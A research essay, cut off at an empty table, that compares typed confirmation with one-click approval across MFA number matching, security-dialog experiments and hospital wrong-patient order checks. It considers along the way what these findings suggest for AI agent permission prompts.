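Sign-in apps provide the most widely used form of typed confirmation, which also has the clearest reason to work. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a user who has entered a password to also prove their identity in another way. In the popular one-tap version, the user taps "Approve" on a phone notification.

An attacker who has stolen a user's password can trigger the same approval notification as a real login. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who send hundreds of notifications in a short time until the user approves one by accident, out of annoyance, or because it seems legitimate. Security specialists call this MFA fatigue.

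Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, before repeated requests could wear them down. The article does not explain how Microsoft measured this, so the figure is best treated as rough. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 stolen passwords who sent one notification to each owner would get into about ten accounts.

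Weinert's definition of a simple approval covers entering a PIN as well as clicking, because neither requires users to know anything about the session they are approving. The PIN shows who is holding the phone, but it is the same whether the user or an attacker started the sign-in.

People are far worse at spotting an attacker's request when they are expecting a notification. In *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication*, Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who signs in at the same moment as the user, so that two nearly identical notifications arrive on the user's phone. They tested this with 75 pairs of users and attackers. Only 5% of people raised doubts, and most approved both requests. Some weren't suspicious of a second notification because they had often received duplicates when their phone connection was poor.

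The gap between 1% and this result probably comes more from the situation than from the people. Microsoft's figure seems to describe unexpected requests, whereas the people in the simulation had just signed in and were waiting for one. Someone who has just given an AI agent a task is also waiting for requests, which is a reason not to take much comfort from the 1%.

Number matching defends against both attacks. Suppose a user signs in on a laptop, and the login screen shows the number 82. The user approves the sign-in by typing 82 into a notification on their phone. If an attacker tries to sign in from elsewhere, the attacker's screen shows a different number, say 47. A user who isn't signing in has no number to type. If the user happens to be signing in at the same moment and types 82 into the attacker's notification, the service rejects it because it expects 47 for that session.

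The number ties the approval to a session the user can see, so the user does not have to spot the attack, remember where they are supposed to be, or even know that such attacks exist. Of the four effects of typing, this is closest to the test of knowledge, although the user reads the answer from a second screen rather than recalling it.

Displaying the number in both places without asking the user to retype it does not work nearly as well. In an experiment by Jubur and colleagues, 65 participants saw a code on the login screen and a code in the notification, and had to tap "Approve" only if the two matched. Each participant handled 24 sign-ins, half of them attacks in which the codes differed. Participants approved 97% of the genuine sign-ins and 49.6% of the attacks.

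The study's conditions made attacks easier to catch. The researchers had explained the method, let participants practise, and told them they could deny anything suspicious. Attacks made up half of all sign-ins, far more than in real life. Yet only 41.5% of participants said afterwards that they always checked the code. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people detected 31% of attacks with plain one-tap approval. Showing a code may therefore have helped somewhat, but differences between the studies could also explain the improvement.

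The experiment also gives some evidence about delay. Participants took about eight seconds on average to respond, whether the sign-in was genuine or an attack. They were about a second faster when they used only a phone than when they used a computer and a phone, but they approved nearly the same share of attacks. A one-second difference is too small to show much about the effect of delay. Still, the participants who approved attacks had time to compare four characters and evidently did not do so.

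If users had been required to type the code from the login screen, the service would have made the comparison for them. Jubur and colleagues recommend making users enter or select the matching code, but they did not test that version. Prakash and colleagues tested several designs that make users copy something from the login screen, including a two-digit number typed on a keypad that rearranges its digits each time. Their 40 participants found several of the designs about as acceptable as one tap, and better than typing a PIN. That study measured ease of use, not how many attacks the designs stopped. Neither experiment therefore shows how many more attacks people stop when they type a number than when they tap.

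Some designs that Prakash and colleagues tried involve no typing. In one, the login screen tells the user which of eight directions to drag a picture of a key on the phone. This ties the approval to the session as a number does, but a user who drags at random will be right one time in eight.

Microsoft's older method for personal accounts had a similar weakness. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Authenticator Now Requires Manual Number Entry for Personal Account Logins*, users picked the right number from three, but the company has begun to make them type it instead. A user who taps at random to dismiss a notification has a one-in-three chance of approving the attacker. After three notifications, the chance of at least one correct tap is about 70%, compared with about 3% if the user types random two-digit numbers. Windows Central's *Why Microsoft Authenticator ditched multiple-choice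 logins* cautions against simply calling the new method 33 times as secure, because attackers do not usually get in by guessing the number.

The best evidence that number matching works outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft. Weinert reported that MFA fatigue attacks disappeared in studies with real customers when the customers turned on number matching and "additional context", which shows the location of the sign-in and the app involved. But Weinert gave no figures, and customers made both changes at once. Number matching probably accounted for most of the effect, since a user without the number cannot approve by accident, however little of the prompt they read.

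Almost 10,000 organisations were using number matching by September 2022. Microsoft planned to enable it for everyone in May 2023 and remove administrators' controls over the rollout. According to Microsoft's current documentation, number matching is compulsory for all Authenticator app notifications. A few older server systems still offer "Approve" and "Deny".

An attacker can still talk a user into approving a request, for example by phoning, posing as technical support and reading out the number. CISA therefore regards number matching as an interim measure and prefers sign-in methods that resist phishing.

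In 2025, Microsoft went back to one tap for some sign-ins on the same phone that held the user's Authenticator app. The notification often covered the number these users were supposed to type, and they had to tap "I can't see the number" to continue. Microsoft (2025) announced that they would instead tap "Yes" or "No", with the change reaching them between late September and mid-October. The announcement covered every same-device sign-in on Android, but the current documentation limits the change to Microsoft's own mobile apps, such as Outlook and Teams. People who sign in through Edge, Chrome or Safari on the phone still type the number, as do people who sign in on a different device.

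Microsoft maintains that dropping the number adds no risk when the sign-in starts on the phone, because the prompt then appears only on that phone. An attacker on another computer cannot make it appear, so the number is redundant. Microsoft offers no measurement to support this, but its argument shows that it saw the typing as a way to link the approval to the session. If it had also valued the pause or the extra look at the screen, it would have had a reason to keep the number.

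A number could serve the same purpose for AI agents, within limits. Suppose the programmer has three agents running on a computer and approves their requests from a phone. If each agent's window displayed its own number, typing the number would prevent the programmer from approving a request from the wrong agent. But it would not show whether the command was safe. The agent asking permission to delete "billing" would display a valid number, and the programmer could type it without reading the command.

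## Experiments with security and permission dialogs

Three online experiments from 2012 and 2013 directly compare typing with a single click. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to draw attention to the most important line in a security dialog, such as the name of the company behind a program. The methods included typing, delays, highlighting and a swipe of the mouse. In the first two experiments, some people saw a harmless request and others a suspicious one, so the results cover both wrongful refusals of harmless requests and correct refusals of suspicious ones.

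### A game that seemed to need an update

The researchers hid the purpose of these two experiments so that participants would behave normally. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, a dollar to review three browser games. The first two games were on ordinary websites, but the researchers secretly ran the third site. It displayed a message that the game needed a newer version of Silverlight, a Microsoft browser add-on, and pretended to download it. After eight seconds, a fake Windows dialog appeared with an option to install the software.

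The box named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" in the harmless version and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of two "o"s, in the suspicious one. Each participant saw only one box, once.

Some participants could install the software with one click. Others first had to retype the publisher's name in a text box that appeared when they moved the mouse to the install option. Capitalization did not matter, but the researchers disabled pasting so that nobody could copy the name without paying attention to it. Cancelling never required typing.

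When people could confirm an installation with one click, 53 of 87 (61%) installed the suspicious software. When they had to retype text, 31 of 96 (32%) did. The share who installed harmless software changed little, from 64 of 101 (63%) with one click to 50 of 84 (60%) with retyping.

The researchers tested this result by comparing the odds of installing, meaning the number of people who installed divided by the number who did not. With one click, the odds were 53/34, or 1.56, for the suspicious software and 64/37, or 1.73, for the harmless software. The ratio of the two was 0.90, so the false name made hardly any difference. With typing, the odds were 31/65, or 0.48, for the suspicious software and 50/34, or 1.47, for the harmless software, and the ratio dropped to 0.32. If typing had no special effect on suspicious installs, a change this large would happen by chance a little under 2% of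 the time.

Harmless installs fell by about 6% in relative terms, which roughly measures how many people the typing put off. If suspicious installs had fallen by the same proportion, about 55 of the 96 people in the typing group would have installed the suspicious software, but only 31 did. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better judgement. However, the groups were small enough that the true drop in harmless installs could have been as large as 18 percentage points. Some people may also have turned down the harmless version because they didn't want Silverlight, which wouldn't be a mistake.

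### Who noticed the false publisher

After the task, the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list. In the one-click group, 44 of 87 people had installed the suspicious software and could not identify its publisher, compared with 8 of 96 in the typing group.

This is a larger improvement than the one in installs, but it probably overstates how much typing improves decisions. Typing a name helps people remember it, so someone who typed "Miicr0s0ft" without thinking about it could still recognise it in a list a few minutes later and be counted as having made an informed choice. All eight who failed had also typed the false name, so people can copy a word without taking it in.

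Subtracting these people from the total leaves those who installed the software and could later identify its false publisher, "Miicr0s0ft". They made up 9 of the 87 people who clicked and 23 of the 96 who typed, or nearly a quarter of the typing group. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe. Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, followed this up with dialogs that either reassured people about their antivirus software or cast doubt on it. Neither message significantly changed how many people installed the program.

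In the typing group, 29 of 96 people turned down the suspicious software but could not identify the publisher, compared with 11 of 87 in the one-click group. Some had probably cancelled before typing anything, and others may have noticed something odd and forgotten the details. Some may also have misread the name and typed "Microsoft", which would have left the install option inactive because the letters did not match. If they then gave up, the text box stopped a bad installation, much as number matching stops a bad sign-in. The published counts do not show how often this happened.

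### Typing against delays, swipes and highlights

The same experiment tested several designs that take less effort than typing. One was a second small box that asked people to look at the publisher and made them click "OK". Another printed the publisher's name in yellow on black, a style the researchers took from guidance for hazard signs. A third used a yellow highlight that spread across the dialog from the install option to the publisher's name, with or without a five-second wait before people could install. In the "gradual reveal", the name vanished and reappeared letter by letter over four seconds. In the swipe design, people had to move the mouse across the name from left to right.

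| What people had to do before installing | Installed suspicious software | Installed it and could not name the publisher | Installed harmless software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 of 87 (51%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Extra box with "OK" | 53 of 97 (55%) | 45 of 97 (46%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| One click, name in yellow on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 30 of 94 (32%) | 71 of 110 (65%) |
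| One click, spreading highlight | 40 of 94 (43%) | 32 of 94 (34%) | 64 of 92 (70%) |
| Spreading highlight and five-second wait | 30 of 96 (31%) | 14 of 96 (15%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
| Gradual reveal | 31 of 104 (30%) | 25 of 104 (24%) | 54 of 97 (56%) |
| Swipe across the name | 31 of 86 (36%) | 22 of 86 (26%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| Retype the name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 of 96 (8%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

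The extra "OK" had little effect, although the box told people exactly where to look. Typing reduced suspicious installs no more than the gradual reveal or the highlight with a five-second wait did. Typing did better only in the column that depends on people's memory of the name, and its lead there over the highlight with a wait (8% against 15%) could easily be due to chance.

Yellow text alone did surprisingly well. The researchers found no significant difference in overall installs between yellow text and typing, and the yellow text didn't slow anyone down. But all of these participants were seeing the design for the first time, when people are most likely to notice an unusual colour.

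Adding a five-second wait to the spreading highlight lowered suspicious installs by about 11 percentage points, but it also lowered harmless installs by about 10, so it is harder to tell what the wait contributed. Some people may have used the time to reconsider, and others may have just lost patience.

### When typing put people off harmless permissions

The second experiment used the same disguise, but the game asked for permission to use something on the participant's computer. The harmless request was for a website cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, and the suspicious one was for access to all the participant's files and folders. This is closer to an AI agent's permission prompt, because the danger came from the amount of access requested, not from doubt about the publisher.

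Retyping reduced grants of both the suspicious and the harmless permission. With one click, 41 of 81 people granted the suspicious permission. With retyping, 2 of 28 did, which raised the catch rate from 49% to 93%. Considered alone, this looks like the best result for typing in any of the three experiments. But grants of the harmless permission, which let a game store a cookie, also fell, from 47 of 82 to 7 of 30.

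Little of the improvement in the first experiment has to come from better judgement. Harmless grants fell by 59% in relative terms. If typing had put people off suspicious requests to the same degree and done nothing else, about 6 of the 28 people would have granted access to their files, but only two did. The evidence for better judgement is this difference of about four people, and a test of whether typing had reduced suspicious grants more than harmless ones was not significant (p = 0.20).

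Typing did significantly reduce the number of people who granted the suspicious permission and could not identify it afterwards, from 34 of 81 to 0 of 28 (p = 0.014). The objection about memory applies here too, since people are likely to remember a phrase they have just typed. Of the 26 people in the typing group who refused access to their files, 15 could not say afterwards which permission they had refused. They may have refused because the request looked like too much trouble.

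The suspicious request was also roughly twice as long as the harmless one, so people had to type more to grant it. This alone could have led a few more of them to give up. Using two requests of similar length would rule out this explanation.

A longer wait also discouraged people from granting harmless permissions, not just suspicious ones. With a highlight and a five-second wait, 27% of people granted the suspicious permission and 36% granted the harmless one. With a highlight and a ten-second wait, the shares were 19% and 24%. The extra five seconds reduced both about equally, so there is no sign that people spent the time reading.

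It is unclear why harmless approvals held up in the first experiment but not in the second. "Microsoft Corporation" and "Storage: website cookie" take about the same time to type. Familiarity may be part of the reason. People had often installed updates from Microsoft, but Windows browsers did not normally show a permission box like this one, and the button to accept it mentioned "upgraded permissions". Someone who is unsure about a request and only wants to finish reviewing a game has little reason to type anything. Users of AI agents usually want the task done more than these participants wanted to play, so they might give up less often.

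### An instruction hidden in a routine box

In both of these experiments, each person saw one dialog. In the third, the researchers no longer disguised the experiment and tried to produce habituation. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to answer as many pop-up boxes as they could in five minutes, and 872 people finished the study.

At first, the status line in each box only counted how many boxes the person had dismissed, and "Yes" was the only answer available. After two and a half minutes, the "No" button became active and the status line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." The researchers recorded who pressed "No" the first time this message appeared.

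| What people had to do before pressing "Yes" | Pressed "No" at the first chance | Median boxes seen before the change | Median time for the first box | Median time for the last box before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 14% | 54 | 10.5 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| One click, status line in yellow on black | 15% | 50 | 9.7 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Spreading highlight and wait | 59% | 15 | 14.8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
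| Gradual reveal | 56% | 15 | 13.5 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Swipe across the status line | 58% | 17 | 37.0 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Retype the status line | 73% to 74% | 6 | 57.9 seconds | 15.9 seconds |

The yellow text had worked well at first sight but was now no more effective than an ordinary box. Interruptions also outperformed passive notices in an experiment cited in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), where 79% of participants heeded a warning that blocked their way and 13% heeded one that appeared alongside the content.

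Typing had the highest score, but the comparison favours it. Because typing is slow, people in that group had usually dismissed only six boxes when the message changed, while those in the one-click group had dismissed 54. Six boxes may not be enough for a habit to form. The researchers partly addressed this by adding a one-click group that saw the message after 22 boxes. Only 13% of that group responded at once, but they had still dismissed many more boxes than the typing group.

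Bravo-Lillo and colleagues name some other limits. The task didn't involve security, and people may treat a real risk differently. Few people see so many boxes in quick succession at work. Participants who found the boxes annoying also had more reason to look for a way out, which would exaggerate the benefit of the slow designs. The instructions may have strengthened this motive by mentioning that people who performed well might be allowed to finish early.

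The hidden message was also in the line that people had to type, so to press "Yes", someone in the typing group first had to write out an instruction to press "No". Unsurprisingly, this helped. It is more surprising that about a quarter of the group did not press "No" at the first chance, and most of them presumably typed the whole sentence and carried on. The experiment did not test whether typing one line helps people notice a change elsewhere in the box.

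Typing also did not clearly beat the alternatives. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, its lead over the swipe and over the highlight with a wait was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067 for each). Typing took about three times as long as the swipe and twice as long as the wait, even once people were used to it. Some of that time was due to the length of the status line, and a name such as "billing" would be much quicker to type.

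### From one box to twenty

The third experiment could not show that typing prevents habituation, because typing might have given people the same advantage from the first box onwards while their attention declined just as fast as with one click. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) by repeating the experiment and changing the message after one, three or 20 boxes, or after a fixed time. Bravo-Lillo reports the counts for the 2,567 people who finished. The table shows the share of each group that pressed "No" at the first chance.

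| Design | After 1 box | After 3 boxes | After 20 boxes | After the fixed time (median boxes seen) | Median time per box after 20 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% (192) | 1.2 seconds |
| Yellow on black | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% (198) | 1.0 second |
| Spreading highlight and wait | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% (50) | 6.8 seconds |
| Gradual reveal | 77% | 79% | 55% | 56% (48) | 7.0 seconds |
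| Swipe | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% (76.5) | 3.9 seconds |
| Retype | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% (24) | 12.9 seconds |

The share of people who responded fell by more than half between the first dialog box and the twentieth when the box required only one click. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues call this a threefold decrease, which fits the odds of responding better than the share. The designs that made people wait worked very well at first but later became less effective. The response rate stayed level for the swipe design and rose for the typing design.

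This is better evidence than the 2013 result because it compares people who had seen the same number of boxes. After 20 boxes, 87% of those who typed noticed the message, compared with 60% of those who had to wait and 21% of those who could click straight away. People seem to look elsewhere while they wait, whereas those who have to copy a line must look back at it each time.

Surprisingly, people became more attentive with practice. The researchers suggest that those who had to type grew tired of it and became keener to finish early. Participants had agreed to ten minutes of this, and by the twentieth box they had already spent about five minutes copying sentences, so they would have welcomed a message that let them stop. When an AI agent asks for permission, tedium can instead make people less careful, because the quickest way to end the typing is to grant a standing permission, if the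 interface offers one.

About one in six people who started the study did not finish. Typing does not appear to have driven many more people away than one-click approval, since 419 people finished in the typing groups and 433 in the one-click groups. If many people who hate typing had quit, the typing groups could have been left with more patient people.

The result may also depend on the text changing each time. The status line alternated between two sentences and contained a number that went up every time, so people had to look at it to know what to type, unlike a programmer who retypes "billing" from habit all week. The experiment therefore supports making people type text that changes from one request to the next, with much less support for a fixed word such as "delete".

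### A replication of the swipe, but not of typing

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of the 2014 experiment with the original software. They tested only one click and the swipe, and left out typing, which many participants had found annoying and which had stayed slow with practice.

The swipe again worked better than a single click. After one box, 55% of people in the swipe group pressed "No" at the first chance, compared with 28% in the one-click group. The figures were 44% and 22% after three boxes, and 37% and 15% after 20.

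But this time the swipe also seemed prone to habituation. Its success rate fell by 18 percentage points between one box and 20, whereas it had hardly changed in the 2014 experiment. The odds of a correct response roughly halved, as they did with one click. People who swiped were still more attentive after 20 boxes than people who clicked were after one, so the design was useful even though its effect weakened.

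The claim that typing resists habituation comes from the same 2014 experiment, so if the swipe's resistance was partly luck, or peculiar to that group of workers, typing's could be too. Busse and colleagues suggest that Mechanical Turk's population may have changed over the years, and note that people who take part in many studies gain experience with them. They had to work from the published counts because the original researchers no longer had their raw data.

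Their main experiment addressed another weakness of the earlier work, that participants lost nothing by clicking through a warning. Participants decided whether to open messages, and were told to accept those signed by the University of Bonn and refuse the rest, which were signed "Unknown". Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted one from "Unknown".

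Among the 1,236 people in the analysis, the chance of losing up to 50 cents reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. The swipe reduced wrong choices by about 18 points among people who had started with 20 genuine messages, but made little difference for those who had started with one or three.

People with their own files or money at risk may therefore be more attentive than the earlier experiments suggest, whichever kind of confirmation they use. The difference is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many cents would be equivalent to losing a project. The analysis also excluded 60 people who refused every message, on the grounds that they had not followed the instructions. That is reasonable for a study of attention, but it makes the results a poor guide to wrongful refusals.

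### Shorter text, passwords and newer tests

Wording can also affect decisions, and better wording takes up none of the user's time. In the first 2013 experiment, the standard dialog's long buttons included a warning that the publisher would gain complete control of the computer. One variation moved that warning elsewhere and shortened the buttons to "install the software" and "cancel the installation". Suspicious installs fell from 61% to 48%, while harmless installs rose from 63% to 77%. By the researchers' own measure, the ratio of the odds of a suspicious install to the odds of a harmless one, this was at least as good as typing (0.28 compared with 0.32).

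This result calls for caution. People who saw the short buttons were no better at identifying the false publisher (64 of 97 failed, compared with 55 of 87 who saw the standard dialog), so it is not clear how the buttons could have improved their decisions. The experiment also included 28 comparisons, so one or two impressive results could be luck. The same caution applies to the weaker results for typing.

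Bravo-Lillo later tested the effect of text length on its own, with 1,264 people and the same fake game site. Adding a few sentences of technical detail to the dialog made more people install the suspicious software, although the effect reversed when the text was even longer. More people also installed it when the warning to install only from a trusted publisher came at the end of the text instead of the beginning. About two-thirds of those who saw the suspicious version were not paying close attention to it. An agent's prompt that puts the important fact after a long command may have the same problem, and adding a text box would make it longer.

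There is less reason to expect careful reading when people type a password or a fixed word. In another of Bravo-Lillo's experiments, the fake game site displayed an imitation of the Windows box that asks for a password before installing software. Of the 199 people in the largest test of this attack, 41 typed what they later admitted was their real password. Another 63 held back because they were worried about theft. The remaining 95 did not give away a password but showed no sign of recognising the trick, and many of them just didn't want new software. The experiment had no one-click version, so it cannot show whether typing a password made people more or less careful than clicking would have. It does show that some people will type something as valuable as a password into a box they have not examined.

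More recent experiments with AI agents have varied other parts of the permission process. Yan gave everyone the same description of each action and varied only whether the action produced a prompt, ran automatically or was blocked. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compares an ordinary agent prompt with a redesigned one, using ratings from 16 participants. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that tools could require extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. They based these proposals on practitioners' accounts of their own decisions and did not test them.

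## Retyping a patient's identity before a medical order

Hospitals have tested typed confirmation on a far larger scale than any of the online experiments, with professionals doing their ordinary work. They wanted to prevent orders for the wrong patient, an error that is easy to make. For example, a doctor is about to order a blood test when a nurse asks about another patient. The doctor opens that patient's record, answers the question, and then orders the test with the second record still open, so the order goes to the wrong patient.

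Mistaking one patient's record for another's occasionally has terrible results. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe a clinician who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after confusing the baby's record with the mother's. In another case, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order.

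*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews 15 studies of orders entered for the wrong patient. One of the studies traced more than 80% of these errors to interruptions and about 10% to picking the wrong line in a list. In both situations, the clinician usually knows who the order is for.

### Counting orders that clinicians take back

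Hospitals used to rely on staff to report wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, these reports suggested that the average hospital had nine a year. Jason Adelman, a doctor who studies patient safety, developed a way to find them automatically. Software searches order records for cases where a clinician places an order, withdraws it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. Researchers call this a retract-and-reorder event.

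To check the measure, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, followed up 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, they estimated that there were 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. According to Columbia University, one clinician in six had placed at least one.

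The measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected, so it misses every order that stays in the wrong record. One reviewer for the US body that endorsed the measure raised this objection in the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet*, calling the link to errors that reach patients unclear. A fall in the count could also mean either that clinicians are making fewer errors or that they are noticing fewer of them, for instance because they have just confirmed the patient's identity and feel no need to look again.

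### One click against retyping

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians in three groups. One group placed orders as before. In the second, a box showed the patient's name, gender and age whenever a clinician opened the order screen, and the clinician had to click once to verify them. In the third, the order screen stayed blocked until the clinician entered the patient's initials, gender and age.

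The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions. A session is a run of orders that one clinician places for one patient.

| What the clinician had to do | Odds ratio, compared with no check | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click once to verify | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Retype initials, gender and age | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

The ratios compare the odds that a session had a retract-and-reorder event, and a ratio of 1 means the check made no difference. Because these events are rare, the odds nearly equal the rate, so 0.60 means about 40% fewer events. If 90 of every 100,000 sessions had an event without any check, about 76 would have one with the click and about 54 with retyping.

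Clinicians who retyped had about 29% fewer events than those who clicked. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference because the two confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, do not overlap. The interval for clicking comes close to 1, so the true benefit of a click could be very small.

Both checks probably prevented a larger share of real errors than these figures suggest. About 24 of every 100 events the measure finds are not wrong-patient orders, and there is no obvious reason either check would affect those. If their number stayed constant while retyping cut the total from 100 to 60, real errors fell from 76 to 36, or by a little over half. The same calculation for the click gives a fall of about a fifth.

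This trial is the strongest evidence that typed confirmation can be more effective than a single click in real work. But it cannot show which part of retyping helped, because clinicians who retyped had to do more, spend longer, and either remember the patient's details or find them on the screen. No group waited for as long and then clicked.

### Two projects without random assignment

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar check that a Bronx hospital tried in its emergency department. Clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before ordering. They could try again after one wrong entry, in case they had mistyped, but the system blocked them from continuing after a second.

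Retract-and-reorder events fell 35%, from an average of 6.125 a week to 4, over the eight weeks of the project. The drop is similar in size to the trial's but is much weaker evidence. Over eight weeks, these averages come to 49 events before and 32 after, and a difference of 17 is not much larger than chance produces from one two-month period to the next.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new check from the effects of anything else that changed. The hospital might have had fewer patients or more experienced staff after the check was added, or an unusually bad period before it. In the project's own figures, the emergency department's share of all such events in the hospital system fell from 37% to 19%. If those shares cover the same weeks as the averages, events in the other departments rose from about 10 a week to about 17. Events might also have risen in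 the emergency department without the check, in which case the 35% understates its effect. Or something may have changed in how staff worked or how the software recorded orders, in which case the 35% means little.

Lombardi and colleagues also note that a clinician in the wrong record could copy the patient's details and pass, because the box covered only about three-quarters of the screen and left the details visible behind it. However, clinicians told the team that they often realised they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. These remarks were informal, but they suggest that some of the benefit came from the interruption or from looking for the details.

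Another version of the check used a delay instead of typing. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments where a box appeared at the start of every ordering session. Clinicians had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch.

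This study also compared different periods, but it had a better safeguard than the Bronx project. Green and colleagues still found the fall when they compared against inpatient orders from the same period. A hospital-wide change would have affected those orders too, but a change limited to the emergency departments would not.

In separate studies, a click prevented 16% of errors, a click after a short wait prevented 30%, and retyping prevented 40%. Comparing these figures gives some reason to suspect that delay matters, but doesn't establish that it accounts for most of retyping's advantage, because the studies took place in different hospitals, and emergency departments have more of these errors to begin with.

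### Whether the effect lasts

After two years, the rate in Green's emergency departments was still 24.8% below its original level. This is surprising because attention to a one-click box dropped within minutes in the online experiments. According to Journal Watch, the box added 2.1 minutes per shift. Clinicians looked at it for 4.2 seconds on average, so they saw about 30 boxes a shift. Someone who worked four shifts a week would have seen more than 10,000 in two years.

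However, the staff changed. Resident physicians (doctors in training) placed 51% of the orders, according to The Hospitalist, and many of them would have arrived after the box was introduced. These newcomers may have kept the average up while longer-serving colleagues stopped reading it. Two years also leaves more time for unrelated changes than a few months would.

There is less evidence on how long the benefits of retyping last. Adelman's trial ran for about six months, and its odds ratio is an average over that time, so the effect could have been strong at first and weaker by the end. In the Bronx, retyping initially added 6.2 seconds to a session, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. They may have typed faster while paying just as much attention, or they may have learned to copy the details without thinking about the patient.

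Retyping may well last better here than in a coding tool, because the initials and age change with nearly every patient.

### Hours of work for each prevented error

Lombardi and colleagues report that retyping in Adelman's trial added 6.6 seconds to each session. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many sessions it takes to prevent one error, which depends on how often errors occur without retyping.

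The 2009 figure of 58 per 100,000 is a rate per order, but clinicians retyped the patient's identity once per session. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders for the trial, or about 3.6 per session. If each wrong-patient order occurred in a separate session, about 211 of every 100,000 sessions would contain one. If every order in an affected session went to the wrong patient, the figure would be nearer 58. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups* describes a later trial by Adelman's group that measured the rate by session and found about 90 per 100,000.

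The table is based on the assumption that retyping prevents 40% of errors. At 90 errors per 100,000 sessions, retyping would prevent 36 errors, or one every 2,778 sessions. At 6.6 seconds per session, preventing one error would take about five hours.

| Errors per 100,000 sessions without a check | Errors prevented by retyping | Sessions per prevented error | Time per prevented error |
|---|---|---|---|
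| 58 | 23 | 4,310 | 7.9 hours |
| 90 | 36 | 2,778 | 5.1 hours |
| 211 | 84 | 1,185 | 2.2 hours |

Retyping probably took clinicians between two and eight hours for each error it prevented. Green and colleagues calculated 1.5 hours for the delay they tested. Their check was shorter, and they used it in emergency departments, where errors are more common, so each second of checking prevents more of them.

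Five hours of a doctor's time is well spent if it prevents a death, but it is a lot to spend on an error that the doctor would have corrected within ten minutes. The calculation doesn't show which of these better describes the retyping, because it leaves out every error that nobody noticed.

The checks may have prevented more errors than the measure recorded. At 4.2 seconds per box, the 1.5 hours spent per prevented event amounts to about 1,300 boxes. Lombardi and colleagues cite Green's finding that clinicians backed out of about one session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient, which would be six or seven exits for every prevented event. Without the check, clinicians would have noticed some of these errors before ordering anything, but others might have stayed in the wrong record.

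### Photographs, which interrupt nobody

A photograph of the patient at the top of the record requires no clicks or typing from the clinician. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department that was adding photographs to its records. There were 186 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders for patients without a photograph and 133 for patients with one. The researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.57 after adjusting for differences such as how urgently patients needed care.

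Patients were not randomly assigned to have a photograph. The most seriously ill were less likely to have one, and clinicians placed fewer wrong-patient orders for them, perhaps because the clinicians were paying closer attention. This difference would make photographs look less effective than they are. Other differences, which the researchers did not measure, could make photographs look more effective than they are.

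Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found an adjusted odds ratio of 0.60 in three children's hospitals. They compared patients in a similar way, so the agreement does not rule out hidden differences. The overall rate also fell from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions after all three hospitals began collecting photographs, which is at least consistent with a real effect.

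Adelman later led a randomized trial of patient photographs, described in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Clinicians saw a photograph at the top of the record, in a pop-up they had to click, in both places, or not at all. All three ways of showing a photograph reduced wrong-patient orders. The pop-up was not significantly better than the photograph at the top of the record, and Adelman concluded that adding the pop-up was probably not worth the extra alert fatigue (habituation to warnings).

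| Study | What the clinician had to do | How the researchers compared results | Reported fall in wrong-patient events |
|---|---|---|---|
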